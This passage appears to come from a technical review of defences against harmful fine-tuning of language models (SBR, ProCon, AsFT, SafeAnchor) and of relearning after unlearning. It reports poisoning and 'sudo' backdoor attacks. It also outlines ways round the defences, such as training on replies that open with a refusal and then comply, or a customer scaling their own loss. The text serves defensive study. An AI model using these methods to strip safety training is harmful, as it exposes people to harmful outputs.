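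SBR's harmful score was between 5.1 and 6.2 on every task, so no task was much worse than the average of 5.68. The tables don't include the aligned model's score before fine-tuning, so it's impossible to tell how much of that average comes from the customer's data.

SBR also preserved task performance. Its tiny lead over undefended training isn't meaningful, because it comes from the open-ended instructions, which were tested with only 105 questions. DeepAlign solved more of the maths problems than SBR (88.0% against 82.6%) but did much worse on open-ended instructions. It also lost about a point on each of the classification tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that it lost ground there because each classification answer is a single token, so a constraint on the first few output tokens covers the whole answer. SBR applies its penalty only to anchor prompts, not to the customer's own examples.

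Raising the share of harmful examples made little difference. The table shows SBR's harmful scores on three model families, with film reviews as the task.

| Model | 5% harmful | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.10 | 5.80 | 8.20 | 7.30 | 70.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.40 | 6.30 | 6.50 | 6.20 | 68.95 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 4.20 | 6.80 | 7.80 | 10.30 | 67.55 |

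Lu and colleagues state that SBR kept the harmful score below 10 at every ratio on every model, but this is not quite true of Gemma at the 30% ratio. The results for Vaccine also seem to contain a copying error. Three of its four harmful scores on Qwen, and its stated average, are identical to those on Llama. Neither slip changes the comparison much, because DeepAlign, the next-best defence, averaged between 25 and 28 on the three models.

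SBR's harmful score also stayed low in a longer run of 50 epochs (about 1,560 updates), while the scores of the other defences rose. Attackers who have the weights can train for much longer than this, and without the SBR penalty.

In the backdoor test, the attacker tried to train a model to answer harmful requests only when they contained a secret trigger. Half of the harmful requests in the training data ended in the word "sudo" and came with harmful answers, and the other half came with refusals. This attack is harder for a company to notice because the model behaves well in ordinary safety tests. Without a defence, the harmful score was 3.20 on plain requests and 65.68 on requests with the trigger. With SBR, the scores were 1.80 and 4.70. DeepAlign's score with the trigger was 16.90, and Vaccine and Booster gave no useful protection. SBR's protection extended to requests with the trigger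 even though the anchor prompts used in its penalty don't contain it.

### One anchor, at the last layer

SBR remains effective with far fewer than its usual eight anchors. With one randomly chosen anchor prompt, the harmful score on the film-review task fell from 67.8 to about 6. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment three times for each number of anchors, drawing new prompts each time, and found that the choice of prompt made little difference. They settled on eight anchors because that number gave the highest task accuracy and training took only 1.07 times as long as usual. With sixteen or more, training took 1.18 to 1.39 times as long without much benefit.

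The layer matters far more than the number of anchors. Lu and colleagues applied the penalty at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. At layer 2 the harmful score was 76.8, worse than with no defence. It fell gradually with depth but was still 55.9 at layer 30, then dropped to 5.8 at layer 32.

Two layers above the anchor were enough to undo it. This fits the redundancy argument, since those layers can learn to process the same state differently. They can also use the states of other prompt tokens, which the penalty doesn't hold in place. Lu and colleagues tested only even-numbered layers, so they don't report results for a single layer above the anchor.

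The size of the gap may partly reflect the weight $\lambda$. Hidden states tend to be smaller in early layers, so a given $\lambda$ would allow larger changes relative to their size there. Lu and colleagues don't mention adjusting $\lambda$ for each layer. On the film-review task with the standard placement, they got harmful scores of 5.8, 7.2 and 4.1 with weights of 50, 100 and 200, while weights of 5 or less gave too little protection. At 200, task accuracy fell by 1.7 points compared with undefended training. Testing a similar range of weights at layer 30 would show whether the failure there is due to position.

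### How one request could protect others

The loss has no term for the thousands of harmful requests that are not anchors. To explain why SBR works on them too, Lu and colleagues measured distances between final hidden states in the aligned model. They used a question about making a homemade bomb as the anchor and compared it with 100 other harmful requests and 100 film reviews. The average squared distance from the anchor was 2.5 for the harmful requests and 6.8 for the reviews. They argue that harmful requests of all kinds lead to nearly the same refusal state, and that because neural networks are continuous, holding one point in that region in place also keeps nearby points in place.

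The argument is informal, and writing it out reveals a gap. Let $a$ be the anchor prompt, $x$ another harmful request, $h_0$ the aligned model's final state and $h_\theta$ the fine-tuned model's. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\| \le \|h_\theta(x) - h_\theta(a)\| + \|h_\theta(a) - h_0(a)\| + \|h_0(a) - h_0(x)\|$$

The left side is how far fine-tuning has moved the hidden state of the unprotected request. The penalty keeps the middle term on the right small, and the last term is the distance between the two requests in the aligned model, which Lu and colleagues measured. But the loss does not limit the first term, which is the distance between the two requests after fine-tuning.

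Continuity implies only that very similar inputs produce similar states, which doesn't close this gap. Questions about bombs and tax evasion are not similar inputs, even if the aligned model brings them to similar states by the last layer. Fine-tuning could in principle teach the model to separate those states again.

Lu and colleagues plotted the final hidden states after fine-tuning with SBR, and those for harmful requests were still clustered around the anchor. These requests came from the attacker's training set, so the customer's loss had acted directly on their states, which makes the result stronger than it would be for requests the model had never seen.

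A possible explanation is that the easiest way for a model to fit a hundred harmful examples is to become more compliant in general. That shift would also move the anchor's state, so the penalty prevents it. The model would then have to learn each harmful example as an exception, which takes more training and carries over less to new requests. If this is right, a single anchor should work against light training and become less reliable as training intensifies.

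The comparison between 2.5 and 6.8 is less informative than it looks, because the film reviews differ from the harmful requests in topic, format and the kind of answer they call for. The final state at the end of a prompt mostly reflects what the model is about to write, so a review that calls for a one-word label would be far from a request that calls for a refusal even if the model did not represent harm at all. Harmless questions worded like the harmful requests, such as how to make a homemade cake, would be a better test.

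Lu and colleagues didn't measure whether SBR makes models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. They expect it to interfere little with ordinary abilities because they believe the directions governing refusal are largely perpendicular to those used for other tasks. However, in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe et al. (2026) found that in five Llama and Qwen models, subspaces that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and safe and unsafe prompts activated overlapping representations. SBR's good task scores don't settle the disagreement, because a penalty on eight prompts might do little damage even if safe and useful behaviour share most of their mechanisms.

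The data may also have made the attack easier to defend against. Lu and colleagues drew the attacker's examples and the test requests from separate parts of BeaverTails, so no request appears in both, but the two sets share the same style and range of subjects. They describe the anchor prompts as a third part of the dataset, but many of the 24 they list look handwritten, and several resemble requests in the attack data. For example, the anchors and the attack data both include questions about making a bomb and making methamphetamine, though the attack data use the slang name "crank" for the drug.

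When an anchor closely matches a training example, the penalty counteracts training on that example almost directly. The three random draws suggest that SBR doesn't depend on such matches, since a single anchor can resemble only a few of the attacker's requests. But an attacker, or people who later use the model, could choose harmful subjects far from anything on the list, so a test on a different dataset would be more convincing.

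### After the first token

During fine-tuning, SBR holds in place the final hidden state from which the model chooses the first token of its reply. The mathematics supports a much narrower claim than the one Lu and colleagues make in their summary for general readers, that SBR keeps the model safe however its parameters change.

When a language model generates its second token, it attends to the prompt through the states that enter each layer. It uses the state that leaves the last layer only to score the next token, so the anchored vector can influence the rest of the reply only through the first token the model picks. Later tokens come from hidden states that the penalty doesn't apply to. If the first token is "I", the model could go on to write "I can't help with that" or "I can explain how", and the penalty could be zero in either case.

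Holding the start of a reply in place may also keep the rest of it safe. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), the source of DeepAlign, presents evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. It proposed protecting those tokens during fine-tuning, and SBR's low harmful scores suggest that holding even the first one can do much to preserve safety. However, the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that constraining the first tokens is not enough, because the 2024 method still let many attacks through when the training data contained harmful examples.

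Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful examples and measured how likely it was to open its reply to each of 110 harmful requests with a refusal. The probability was above 0.9 for 32 of the requests. In 22 of those cases, the model began by refusing and then gave harmful content.

They also ran the only independent test of SBR so far. They fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples with no ordinary task data, then asked for malicious code. The average attack success rate was 95.08% with no defence and 73.06% with SBR. Results with SBR varied widely between models. On one set of requests, attacks succeeded 40.91% of the time on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 96.97% of the time on Mistral-7B, where SBR did no better than no defence.

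The aligned models already complied with 52.03% of these requests before any harmful training, which makes this result look much worse than those Lu and colleagues reported. SBR can only preserve a model's original behaviour, so at best it could have prevented the further increase of about 43 points. It prevented roughly half of that increase. The SBR paper lists this dependence on the original model's alignment as a limitation.

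The training was also more intense. All the examples were harmful, compared with at most 30% in Lu and colleagues' experiments, and the learning rate was 20 times higher. Anchoring a single position may be enough to protect a model in mild training but not in intense training. Tian and colleagues didn't vary these settings for SBR, so it isn't clear which mattered.

Their experiments with their own defence, SafeHold, suggest that the problem is the missing protection after the first token. Like SBR, SafeHold uses eight harmful requests. One part of its loss keeps the first-token probabilities close to the aligned model's, which is nearly equivalent to SBR's constraint. Another part trains the model to produce a complete two-sentence refusal to each request.

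| What the loss protects | Average attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.08 |
| Final hidden state at the first position (SBR) | 73.06 |
| First-token probabilities only | 71.91 |
| First-token probabilities, plus training on the first refusal token | 61.68 |
| Complete refusal text only | 43.34 |
| First-token probabilities and complete refusal text (SafeHold) | 23.05 |

The first-token version of SafeHold did about as well as SBR, and adding the complete refusal text cut attack success by two thirds. Strengthening the first-token constraint instead did not reliably lower attack success. On Llama-3.1-8B, average attack success was 76.67% with a constraint weight of 0.6, 47.22% with 1.5 and 92.39% with 3.0.

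These figures may not be reliable, partly because Tian and colleagues implemented SBR themselves as a competitor to their own method. Their undefended models also refused 58.95% of harmless prompts on average while complying with nearly all the harmful ones, which is strange and may mean that the training damaged the models in other ways. With SBR, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B refused 20.48% of harmless prompts, up from 0.40% before fine-tuning. This increase suggests that the training caused the extra refusals, but it doesn't show whether SBR or the harmful data was responsible.

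Still, the ablation compares versions of one method under the same conditions, and the gap between 71.91% and 23.05% is large. It suggests that storing hidden states along a whole refusal, instead of only at its start, could improve SBR, though Lu and colleagues don't try this.

An attacker who knew about SBR could exploit the same weakness by training the model on answers that open with a refusal and then comply. This would teach the model to give harmful answers while hardly moving the anchored states. Lu and colleagues used ordinary BeaverTails answers as attack data, so their harmful scores don't measure this attack.

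### Who adds the penalty

SBR works only while its penalty is in the training loss, so it suits a company that runs the whole training procedure. It does not make released weights more resistant to training without the penalty.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new organisations in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. This removes one of the best-known services of the kind Lu and colleagues had in mind, though other companies still offer fine-tuning.

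Some of those give customers enough control to undermine SBR. Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, lets customers supply their own loss function, according to the company's *Loss Functions* page. The company could still add an anchor penalty, but its effect would depend on its size relative to the customer's loss, which the customer could multiply by a thousand. In the two-dimensional example, this would have the same effect as cutting $\lambda$ from 50 to 0.05. The company would also have to limit the customer's loss, for instance by rescaling its gradients.

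SBR also doesn't protect against jailbreaks, a limitation that Lu and colleagues state. It preserves the aligned model's weaknesses along with its refusals. A company could first repair a model with a method like JPU and then use SBR to preserve the repair during customers' fine-tuning, but nobody has tested the combination.

Lu and colleagues also haven't tested SBR on an unlearned model. The loss would work unchanged, with the unlearned model as the reference and questions about the removed material as the anchor prompts. But it is doubtful that one anchor would still be enough. The explanation for the single-anchor result assumes that an aligned model maps all harmful requests to similar states, and unlearning doesn't necessarily do that. LUNAR, for example, keeps the states for forgotten questions as far apart as they were before. Relearning data can also be harmless, so the model might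 recover facts without the general shift towards compliance that the penalty would limit.

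## ProCon, AsFT and SafeAnchor: anchoring a direction or a set of weights

ProCon, AsFT and SafeAnchor act during fine-tuning, as SBR does, but they constrain a direction or the weights rather than individual hidden states. ProCon limits movement along the refusal direction, the direction in hidden-state space that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. AsFT discourages weight changes that depart from the direction in which alignment training moved the weights. SafeAnchor keeps new training away from the small set of weight changes that most affect safe behaviour.

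### Accidental and deliberate loss of safety

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 everyday instructions. Attacks succeeded 6.12% of the time before this training and 61.18% afterwards. When they added 100 examples of compliance with malicious instructions, about 0.6% of the data, the success rate reached 67.06%.

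Those averages combine two sets of plain harmful requests with four kinds of jailbreak, so they hide most of the effect of the attack examples. GPT-4o also graded the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful). On plain AdvBench requests, the average grade was 1.03 before fine-tuning, 2.02 after harmless fine-tuning and 3.42 after fine-tuning with the attack examples. On the jailbreaks, harmless data alone raised the grades from below 2 to between 3.26 and 4.49. Harmless fine-tuning therefore mainly reduced resistance to jailbreaks, and the attack examples extended that loss to plain requests.

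Deliberate attacks are also harder to defend against in principle, because the training loss falls whenever the model becomes more compliant with harmful requests. Training will therefore keep moving towards any harmful solution that the defence leaves open. With harmless data, the loss doesn't reward this compliance, so a defence only has to prevent a side effect.

### ProCon: limiting movement along the refusal direction

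To find the refusal direction at layer $l$, Du and colleagues take the hidden state of each prompt's last token, average these states separately over malicious and harmless instructions, and subtract:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{\mu^{(l)} - \nu^{(l)}}{\|\mu^{(l)} - \nu^{(l)}\|}$$

Here $\mu^{(l)}$ is the average for malicious instructions and $\nu^{(l)}$ is the average for harmless ones. Earlier research found that pushing hidden states along this direction makes a model refuse, and removing the direction makes it comply.

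The ProCon paper recalculated the refusal direction at intervals during harmless fine-tuning and measured its cosine similarity to the original. In Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2, the direction drifted throughout the ten epochs, most sharply in the first. The paper suggests this is because the training loss is highest at the start and so produces the largest updates. The drift was larger in deeper layers of the Llama models and greatest in the middle layers of Qwen2.

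ProCon, short for projection constraint, records how far each hidden state extends along the original refusal direction and penalises later changes in that number. For token $j$ of a training answer, with hidden state $x_j^{(l)}$, the loss is

$$z_j^{(l)} = r^{(l)\top} x_j^{(l)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{j} \big|z_j^{(l)} - z_{j,0}^{(l)}\big|$$

where $z_{j,0}^{(l)}$ is the value before fine-tuning. Unlike SBR, ProCon applies its penalty to the customer's own examples, at every layer, and needs no harmful requests once it has the direction.

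Despite the name "anchoring", the refusal direction can still change under this penalty. Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, with harmful requests averaging $(4, 0)$ and harmless ones $(0, 0)$, so the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$. If training moves the harmless average to $(0, 3)$ without moving any state along the original direction, the penalty is zero. But the difference between the averages is now $(4, -3)$, whose cosine similarity to the original direction is only 0.8. If the training data contain no harmful requests, the penalty also doesn't stop their average from moving to $(1, 0)$. With the harmless average still at $(0, 0)$, the cosine similarity would stay at 1, but the gap between the averages would shrink by three quarters.

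ProCon reduced both the measured drift and the attack success rate. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that drift is one cause of the lost safety. They don't report a control that constrains movement along a random direction, which would strengthen their case because any penalty on hidden states might slow harmful changes.

### Strong constraints early in training

A light constraint ($\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2) preserved task performance but gave limited protection, while a strong one ($\alpha$ of 1 or 2) protected better but hindered learning. Because the drift is sharpest early, Du and colleagues apply the strong constraint only during warm-up, then fine-tune without it. The Llama models needed about four warm-up epochs and Qwen2 about sixteen. The final version also adds 1,000 safety examples to the data, so the penalty covers harmful requests too, and this roughly halves the warm-up.

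The table gives average attack success rates in percent. SWAT, an earlier method by the same lead author, shifts more of the learning to parts of the network that matter less for safety.

| Training method | Llama-2-7B, harmless data | Llama-3-8B, harmless data | Qwen2-7B, harmless data | Llama-2-7B, 100 attack examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.12 | 5.73 | 18.91 | 6.12 |
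| Standard fine-tuning | 61.18 | 71.30 | 69.09 | 67.06 |
| SWAT | 27.82 | 31.37 | 55.87 | 53.36 |
| ProCon, light constraint throughout | 28.82 | 62.70 | 36.27 | 55.97 |
| ProCon, strong constraint early | 20.49 | 37.88 | 33.52 | 39.82 |
| SWAT with safety examples | 24.82 | 11.03 | 20.91 | 32.00 |
| ProCon, strong early, with safety examples | 12.88 | 9.15 | 17.58 | 15.21 |

ProCon did not reduce task performance. On harmless data, Llama-2's reasoning accuracy rose from 41.6% to 66.0% with standard fine-tuning and to 67.0% with the final version of ProCon. Running standard fine-tuning for as long as ProCon made safety worse and didn't improve task accuracy, so extra training doesn't explain ProCon's results.

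The early schedule beat the light constraint on every model, though the two differ in both strength and timing. Keeping a very light constraint after the warm-up did not reliably help. On Llama-3, ProCon without safety examples did worse than SWAT, and the light version barely helped.

Much of the protection against the deliberate attack came from the safety examples. On plain AdvBench requests, standard fine-tuning with these examples had an average harmfulness grade of 1.68, and adding ProCon lowered it only to 1.58. ProCon with the early constraint but no safety examples scored 2.72. ProCon's contribution is clearer on jailbreaks. Across all six tests, standard fine-tuning with safety examples had an attack success rate of 46.43%, which ProCon reduced to 15.21%.

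ProCon worked less well when it constrained only the last layer than when it constrained every layer. On Llama-2 with harmless data, the attack success rate was 48.33% with the last layer alone and 28.82% with every layer. SBR, which worked only at the last layer, fixes the whole hidden state there, whereas ProCon fixes one number per token, and a model can change a lot without changing that number.

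### AsFT: staying close to the direction of alignment

Many developers publish two versions of a model, one before alignment and one after. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtract the weights of the first from those of the second to get an alignment direction $d$. They then split each fine-tuning update $\Delta W$ into a part along $d$ and a part orthogonal to it, and penalise the orthogonal part:

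$$C = d\,(d^\top d)^{-1} d^\top, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|(I - C)\,\Delta W\|^2$$

The idea behind AsFT came from measuring how far the weights could move before safety failed. In Llama-2, they could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as in the direction of a harmful fine-tuning run. The ratio was 44 in Qwen-2 and 67 in Gemma-2. AsFT calls the resulting safe region a "narrow safety basin". Harmful updates to Llama-2 were also almost orthogonal to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006.

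Near-orthogonality to the alignment direction is weak evidence that a direction is dangerous, because most directions in such a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal to it. Random directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.0085, yet Yang and colleagues start from an earlier finding that random changes of limited size preserve safety. They say they also compared harmless updates with the alignment direction, but their table omits those results.

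AsFT's penalty is ambiguous because it depends on what $d$ is. If $d$ is one long vector, the orthogonal part makes up more than 99.99% of the squared length of both harmful and random updates, so AsFT would behave almost like a plain limit on distance from the aligned weights. If $d$ is a square matrix for each layer and has full rank, then $C$ is the identity matrix and the penalty is always zero. The results rule out a penalty of zero, but anyone reproducing AsFT would need the published code to see what the penalty does.

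One of the ablations has the same problem. Penalising movement along the alignment direction, instead of orthogonal to it, left harmful scores high at every strength. This is expected on the one-vector reading, since almost none of the update lies along that direction. Penalising the whole update with the same $\lambda$ would show whether the alignment direction adds anything.

### AsFT against poisoned data

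Yang and colleagues mainly tested deliberate attacks. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA for ten epochs, usually on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The table shows harmful scores on four tasks. Safe LoRA, a competing method, moves the weights back towards an alignment subspace after fine-tuning.

| Task | Standard fine-tuning | Lisa, from the aligned model | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
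| Film reviews | 48.0 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| News topics | 17.6 | 16.8 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| School maths | 56.0 | 16.0 | 36.0 | 14.4 |
| Open-ended instructions | 20.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Average | 35.5 | 10.8 | 14.5 | 6.9 |

AsFT also had the highest average task score, 65.63 against 63.10 for standard fine-tuning. On the news task, it lowered the average harmful score across four models from 43.1 to 7.6, though Llama-3-8B still scored 15.2. With harmful examples from BeaverTails, the harmful score was 14.4 for AsFT and 37.2 for standard fine-tuning. When the harmful share of the data was raised to 20%, AsFT scored 6.0 and standard fine-tuning scored 46.8.

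Standard fine-tuning caused almost no accidental loss of safety in these experiments. On the news task without harmful examples, the harmful score was 2.4 with standard fine-tuning and 1.6 with AsFT.

If a developer hasn't released the unaligned model, AsFT can estimate a harmful direction from harmful data and steer training away from it. This version averaged 9.04 on the news task across five dataset sizes, compared with 3.20 for normal AsFT and 14.80 for standard fine-tuning.

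AsFT did much worse in a later test by a competing group. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on film reviews with 10% harmful data and measured a harmful score of 39.9 with AsFT and 78.9 with standard fine-tuning. AsFT therefore prevented about half of the harmful answers, compared with seven eighths on the same task in its own paper. With 50% harmful data, its harmful score rose to 45.8. Peng and colleagues also found AsFT sensitive to the learning rate, while Yang and colleagues had reported low harmful scores over a wide range of learning rates.

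The results also differ for standard fine-tuning. After standard fine-tuning on harmless news data, Llama-2 had a harmful score of 2.4 in the AsFT paper but 45.3 in Peng and colleagues' experiments. Their fine-tuned Llama-2 also solved 70.8% of the school maths problems, compared with 23.8% in the AsFT paper and 32.2% in the ProCon paper. Differences this large suggest very different training or scoring, so the retest is better evidence that AsFT's protection depends on the set-up than of how well AsFT usually works.

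### SafeAnchor: protecting a subspace through several rounds of training

A company may adapt the same model more than once, for example to medicine and later to law. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) addresses the safety that the model loses over these rounds. All the paper's training data are harmless, so the loss it studies is accidental.

SafeAnchor starts with 500 examples that pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. For each example, it calculates the gradient $g_n$ of the answer's log-probability with respect to a layer's LoRA weights, and averages the outer products:

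$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n g_n^\top$$

This is an estimate of the Fisher information matrix. Its leading eigenvectors are the weight changes that most affect the model's answers on these examples. SafeAnchor keeps enough of them to account for 90% of the total variance, only about eight per layer. With a random sample of training data, the variance was not concentrated in so few eigenvectors. The chosen eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix $V$ and span the safety subspace.

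During training on a new domain, SafeAnchor removes the part of the task gradient $g$ that lies in this subspace:

$$\tilde{g} = g - VV^\top g$$

For example, if the protected direction were $(1, 0)$, a gradient of $(3, 4)$ would become $(0, 4)$. Layers that matter less for safety get some of the removed part of the gradient back, so they can still learn the task. A separate anchor loss keeps the model's output probabilities on the safety examples close to what they were before training on the current domain.

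After each domain, SafeAnchor recalculates the subspace and merges the new subspace with the old one. It also tests the model on 200 harmful prompts, using another model to judge whether it refused. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below its starting level, SafeAnchor retrains the model for 200 steps on a mixture of safety and domain examples.

Guo and colleagues adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to medicine, law and programming, using 5,000 examples for each, and later added finance and science. The model's safety score was 91.4 before adaptation, and the table shows its average score over five runs after each domain. SafeGrad removes the parts of each gradient that conflict with safety training.

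| Method | Medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data in each domain | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

After three domains, SafeAnchor's average task score was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for plain LoRA. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the safety score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 with plain LoRA and to 82.6 with SafeAnchor. The order of the three domains made little difference.

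The gradient projection produced most of the improvement in safety. A strict projection raised Llama-2's final safety score from 43.6 to 79.6 but lowered the task score to 58.3. Returning part of the gradient in less important layers improved both, to 82.4 and 60.8. The gain in safety is surprising because this change loosens the protection. The anchor loss then added 1.3 points to the safety score, and the monitoring added 1.5. Removing the updates to the subspace between domains from the full method lowered the safety score to 80.1.

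The safety score averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, so a complete loss of refusals could lower it by at most 33.3 points. Plain LoRA lost 47.8 points in three domains, so at least 14.5 of those must have come from the other two components. The paper reports only the combined score for each method, so the size of SafeAnchor's effect on refusals is unclear.

The monitoring figures are also hard to reconcile. Guo and colleagues calculate the retraining threshold as 86.83, or 95% of the original safety score. The average final score was lower, at 85.2, yet only two of the five runs triggered retraining after the programming domain, and those two ended at about 89. The monitor must have measured something other than the reported safety score.

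Two jailbreak tests show more directly that the model still refuses. Against a shortened version of GCG, the adapted Llama-2 refused 78.4% of harmful requests with SafeAnchor, 54.6% with SafeGrad and 31.2% with plain LoRA. On a separate measure of jailbreak resistance, it scored 81.3 with SafeAnchor and 38.7 with plain LoRA.

### Can a model satisfy the constraint and still lose its safety?

Lu and colleagues argue that models have enough redundant weights to get around constraints of this kind, but they didn't test ProCon, AsFT or SafeAnchor. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from experiments with harmless data, including all of SafeAnchor's and all but one of ProCon's. A method could succeed in these experiments and still fail under a determined attack.

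AsFT is the closest comparison, since it limits weight changes during deliberate poisoning and reports low harmful scores. Shorter training can't explain the difference in results, because AsFT's standard run has about 1,250 updates, twice as many as the main experiments on SBR, and a learning rate five times higher. However, Lu and colleagues used a newer Llama model and only harmful examples in their test of weight distance.

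The two results can both be right, because one shows that harmful solutions exist close to the aligned weights and the other shows that training on a mostly harmless mixture often doesn't reach them. Peng and colleagues' retest suggests that such training reaches them more often in other set-ups.

Peng and colleagues offer their own argument against constraining only weights or only hidden states. If a layer has weights $W_0$, input $h_0$ and activation function $f$, a small change in both alters its output by approximately

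$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0 h_0) \odot (W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\, h_0)$$

Holding the weights fixed leaves the first term, and holding the input fixed leaves the second. But for a given prompt, a layer's input changes only if training has changed the layers below it, so a tight enough limit on all the weights would also limit $\Delta h$. The argument therefore applies to constraints that leave some layers or directions free. In the paper's ablation, constraining either the weights or the hidden states alone did better than AsFT, but constraining both did best.

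Ponkshe et al. challenge AsFT's premise more directly. They took the same difference between aligned and unaligned weights, found its main directions, and kept only the part of a harmful update that lay along them. This made the model slightly more harmful than keeping an equally large part along random directions. On Llama-3.2-1B, with three quarters of the directions kept, the harmfulness grade was 3.66 out of 5, compared with about 3.55 for random directions. Alignment directions are evidently not safe in themselves. AsFT could still work if its penalty restricts updates so much that harmful training is slow in any direction.

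Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* why avoiding sensitive directions at the start of training may not be enough to prevent accidental loss of safety. They assume that safety depends on a few weight directions, that harmless training initially points away from them, and that the curvature of the task loss bends the training path back toward them. Then, early in training, movement into the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to $t^2$, where $t$ is training time. The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, so at least in proportion to $t^4$, and doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

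Du and colleagues found sharp early drift, while the theorem describes a slow start followed by acceleration. These findings seem to conflict, but Du and colleagues took their first measurement after a whole epoch, and the slow phase may have ended by then.

Projecting the gradient at every step can block movement into a fixed subspace, however the training path curves. Springer and colleagues' conclusion that methods based on gradients alone are inadequate is therefore too strong for methods that do this. SafeAnchor comes close, but it recalculates the sensitive directions only after training on a domain, and they can change during that training. It also uses the optimiser AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, so an update can re-enter the subspace even after the projection has removed that part of the gradient.

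A customer who put harmful answers into one of SafeAnchor's domains would exploit both gaps, since the training loss would favor any change that made the model comply with harmful requests. The refusal test after each domain might catch a general loss of safety, but it would probably miss a backdoor of the kind used against SBR.

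## What makes an unlearned model relearn

Researchers have tested few anchor methods against relearning attacks. Studies of other unlearned models give some idea of how these methods would do, because they compare the changes that survive further training with those that disappear. The studies examine how far the weights moved, which directions the hidden states moved in, and which weights changed. Their findings conflict in places, particularly on whether the distance the weights moved matters.

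### How far the weights moved

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied image classifiers small enough that they could train the ideal unlearned model for comparison. Most of their experiments used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The forget set was 500 atypical pictures of aeroplanes. They avoided typical ones because a network can recognise a typical aeroplane without having trained on that picture, which would hide any forgetting.

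A network retrained from scratch without the pictures to be forgotten classified just under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods lowered the original network's accuracy on them to about the same level, so they appeared to have worked. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each network for ten epochs on the retain set alone. The retrained network's accuracy on the forgotten pictures stayed just under 50%. But accuracy rose to nearly 100% after unlearning with SCRUB, which pushes the network's outputs away from the original ones, and with Circuit Breakers, which does the same to its hidden states. The fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten pictures, so the information must still have been in the weights.

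A simple privacy test did not predict this recovery. The test, which tries to detect whether a network was trained on a particular picture, was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 55.0% for Circuit Breakers, compared with 50% for guessing. The recovery also depended partly on familiar data, since accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose somewhat less when the researchers fine-tuned on test images the network had never seen.

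Two measurements helped to predict which networks would relearn. One was the straight-line distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

$$\|\theta_u - \theta_0\|_2$$

The other was linear mode connectivity, which tests networks whose weights lie on the line between the two:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_u$$

If accuracy collapses between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, a barrier separates the two networks. There was such a barrier for the retrained network but not for SCRUB's. SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling had also moved the weights only a short distance. This distance predicted relearning more reliably than the barrier did.

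Siddiqui and colleagues then built methods to increase the distance. The simplest, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes the network on the retain set. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures was 45.8% after Weight Distortion and 58.6% after the relearning attack. Another method adds the distance to the training objective. It made networks already unlearned with SCRUB or Circuit Breakers more resistant to relearning, which is better evidence that distance increases resistance than a correlation across methods.

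Weight Distortion protects against relearning but lowers accuracy. It scored 86.0% on ordinary test images, compared with 93.8% for a network that had not undergone unlearning. The method that maximises distance also failed on ResNet-34, a larger network, where the researchers reused the settings from ResNet-18 and suspect that these were unsuitable. Distance may also be partly a by-product. Adding heavy noise and then training on the retain set resembles a partial retraining from scratch, which could remove information for reasons unrelated to how far the weights end up from their original values.

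### Which directions the hidden states moved in

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* looks for the difference in a language model's hidden states. The researchers ran the forget set through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in all 32 layers, and used principal component analysis to rank the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ by how much the outputs vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variance $\sigma_k^2$, and the minor components form a long tail.

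They measured how much of the change along each component a relearning attack reversed. With $h_o$ for the original vector, $h_u$ for the vector after unlearning and $h_r$ for the vector after relearning, the recovery ratio is

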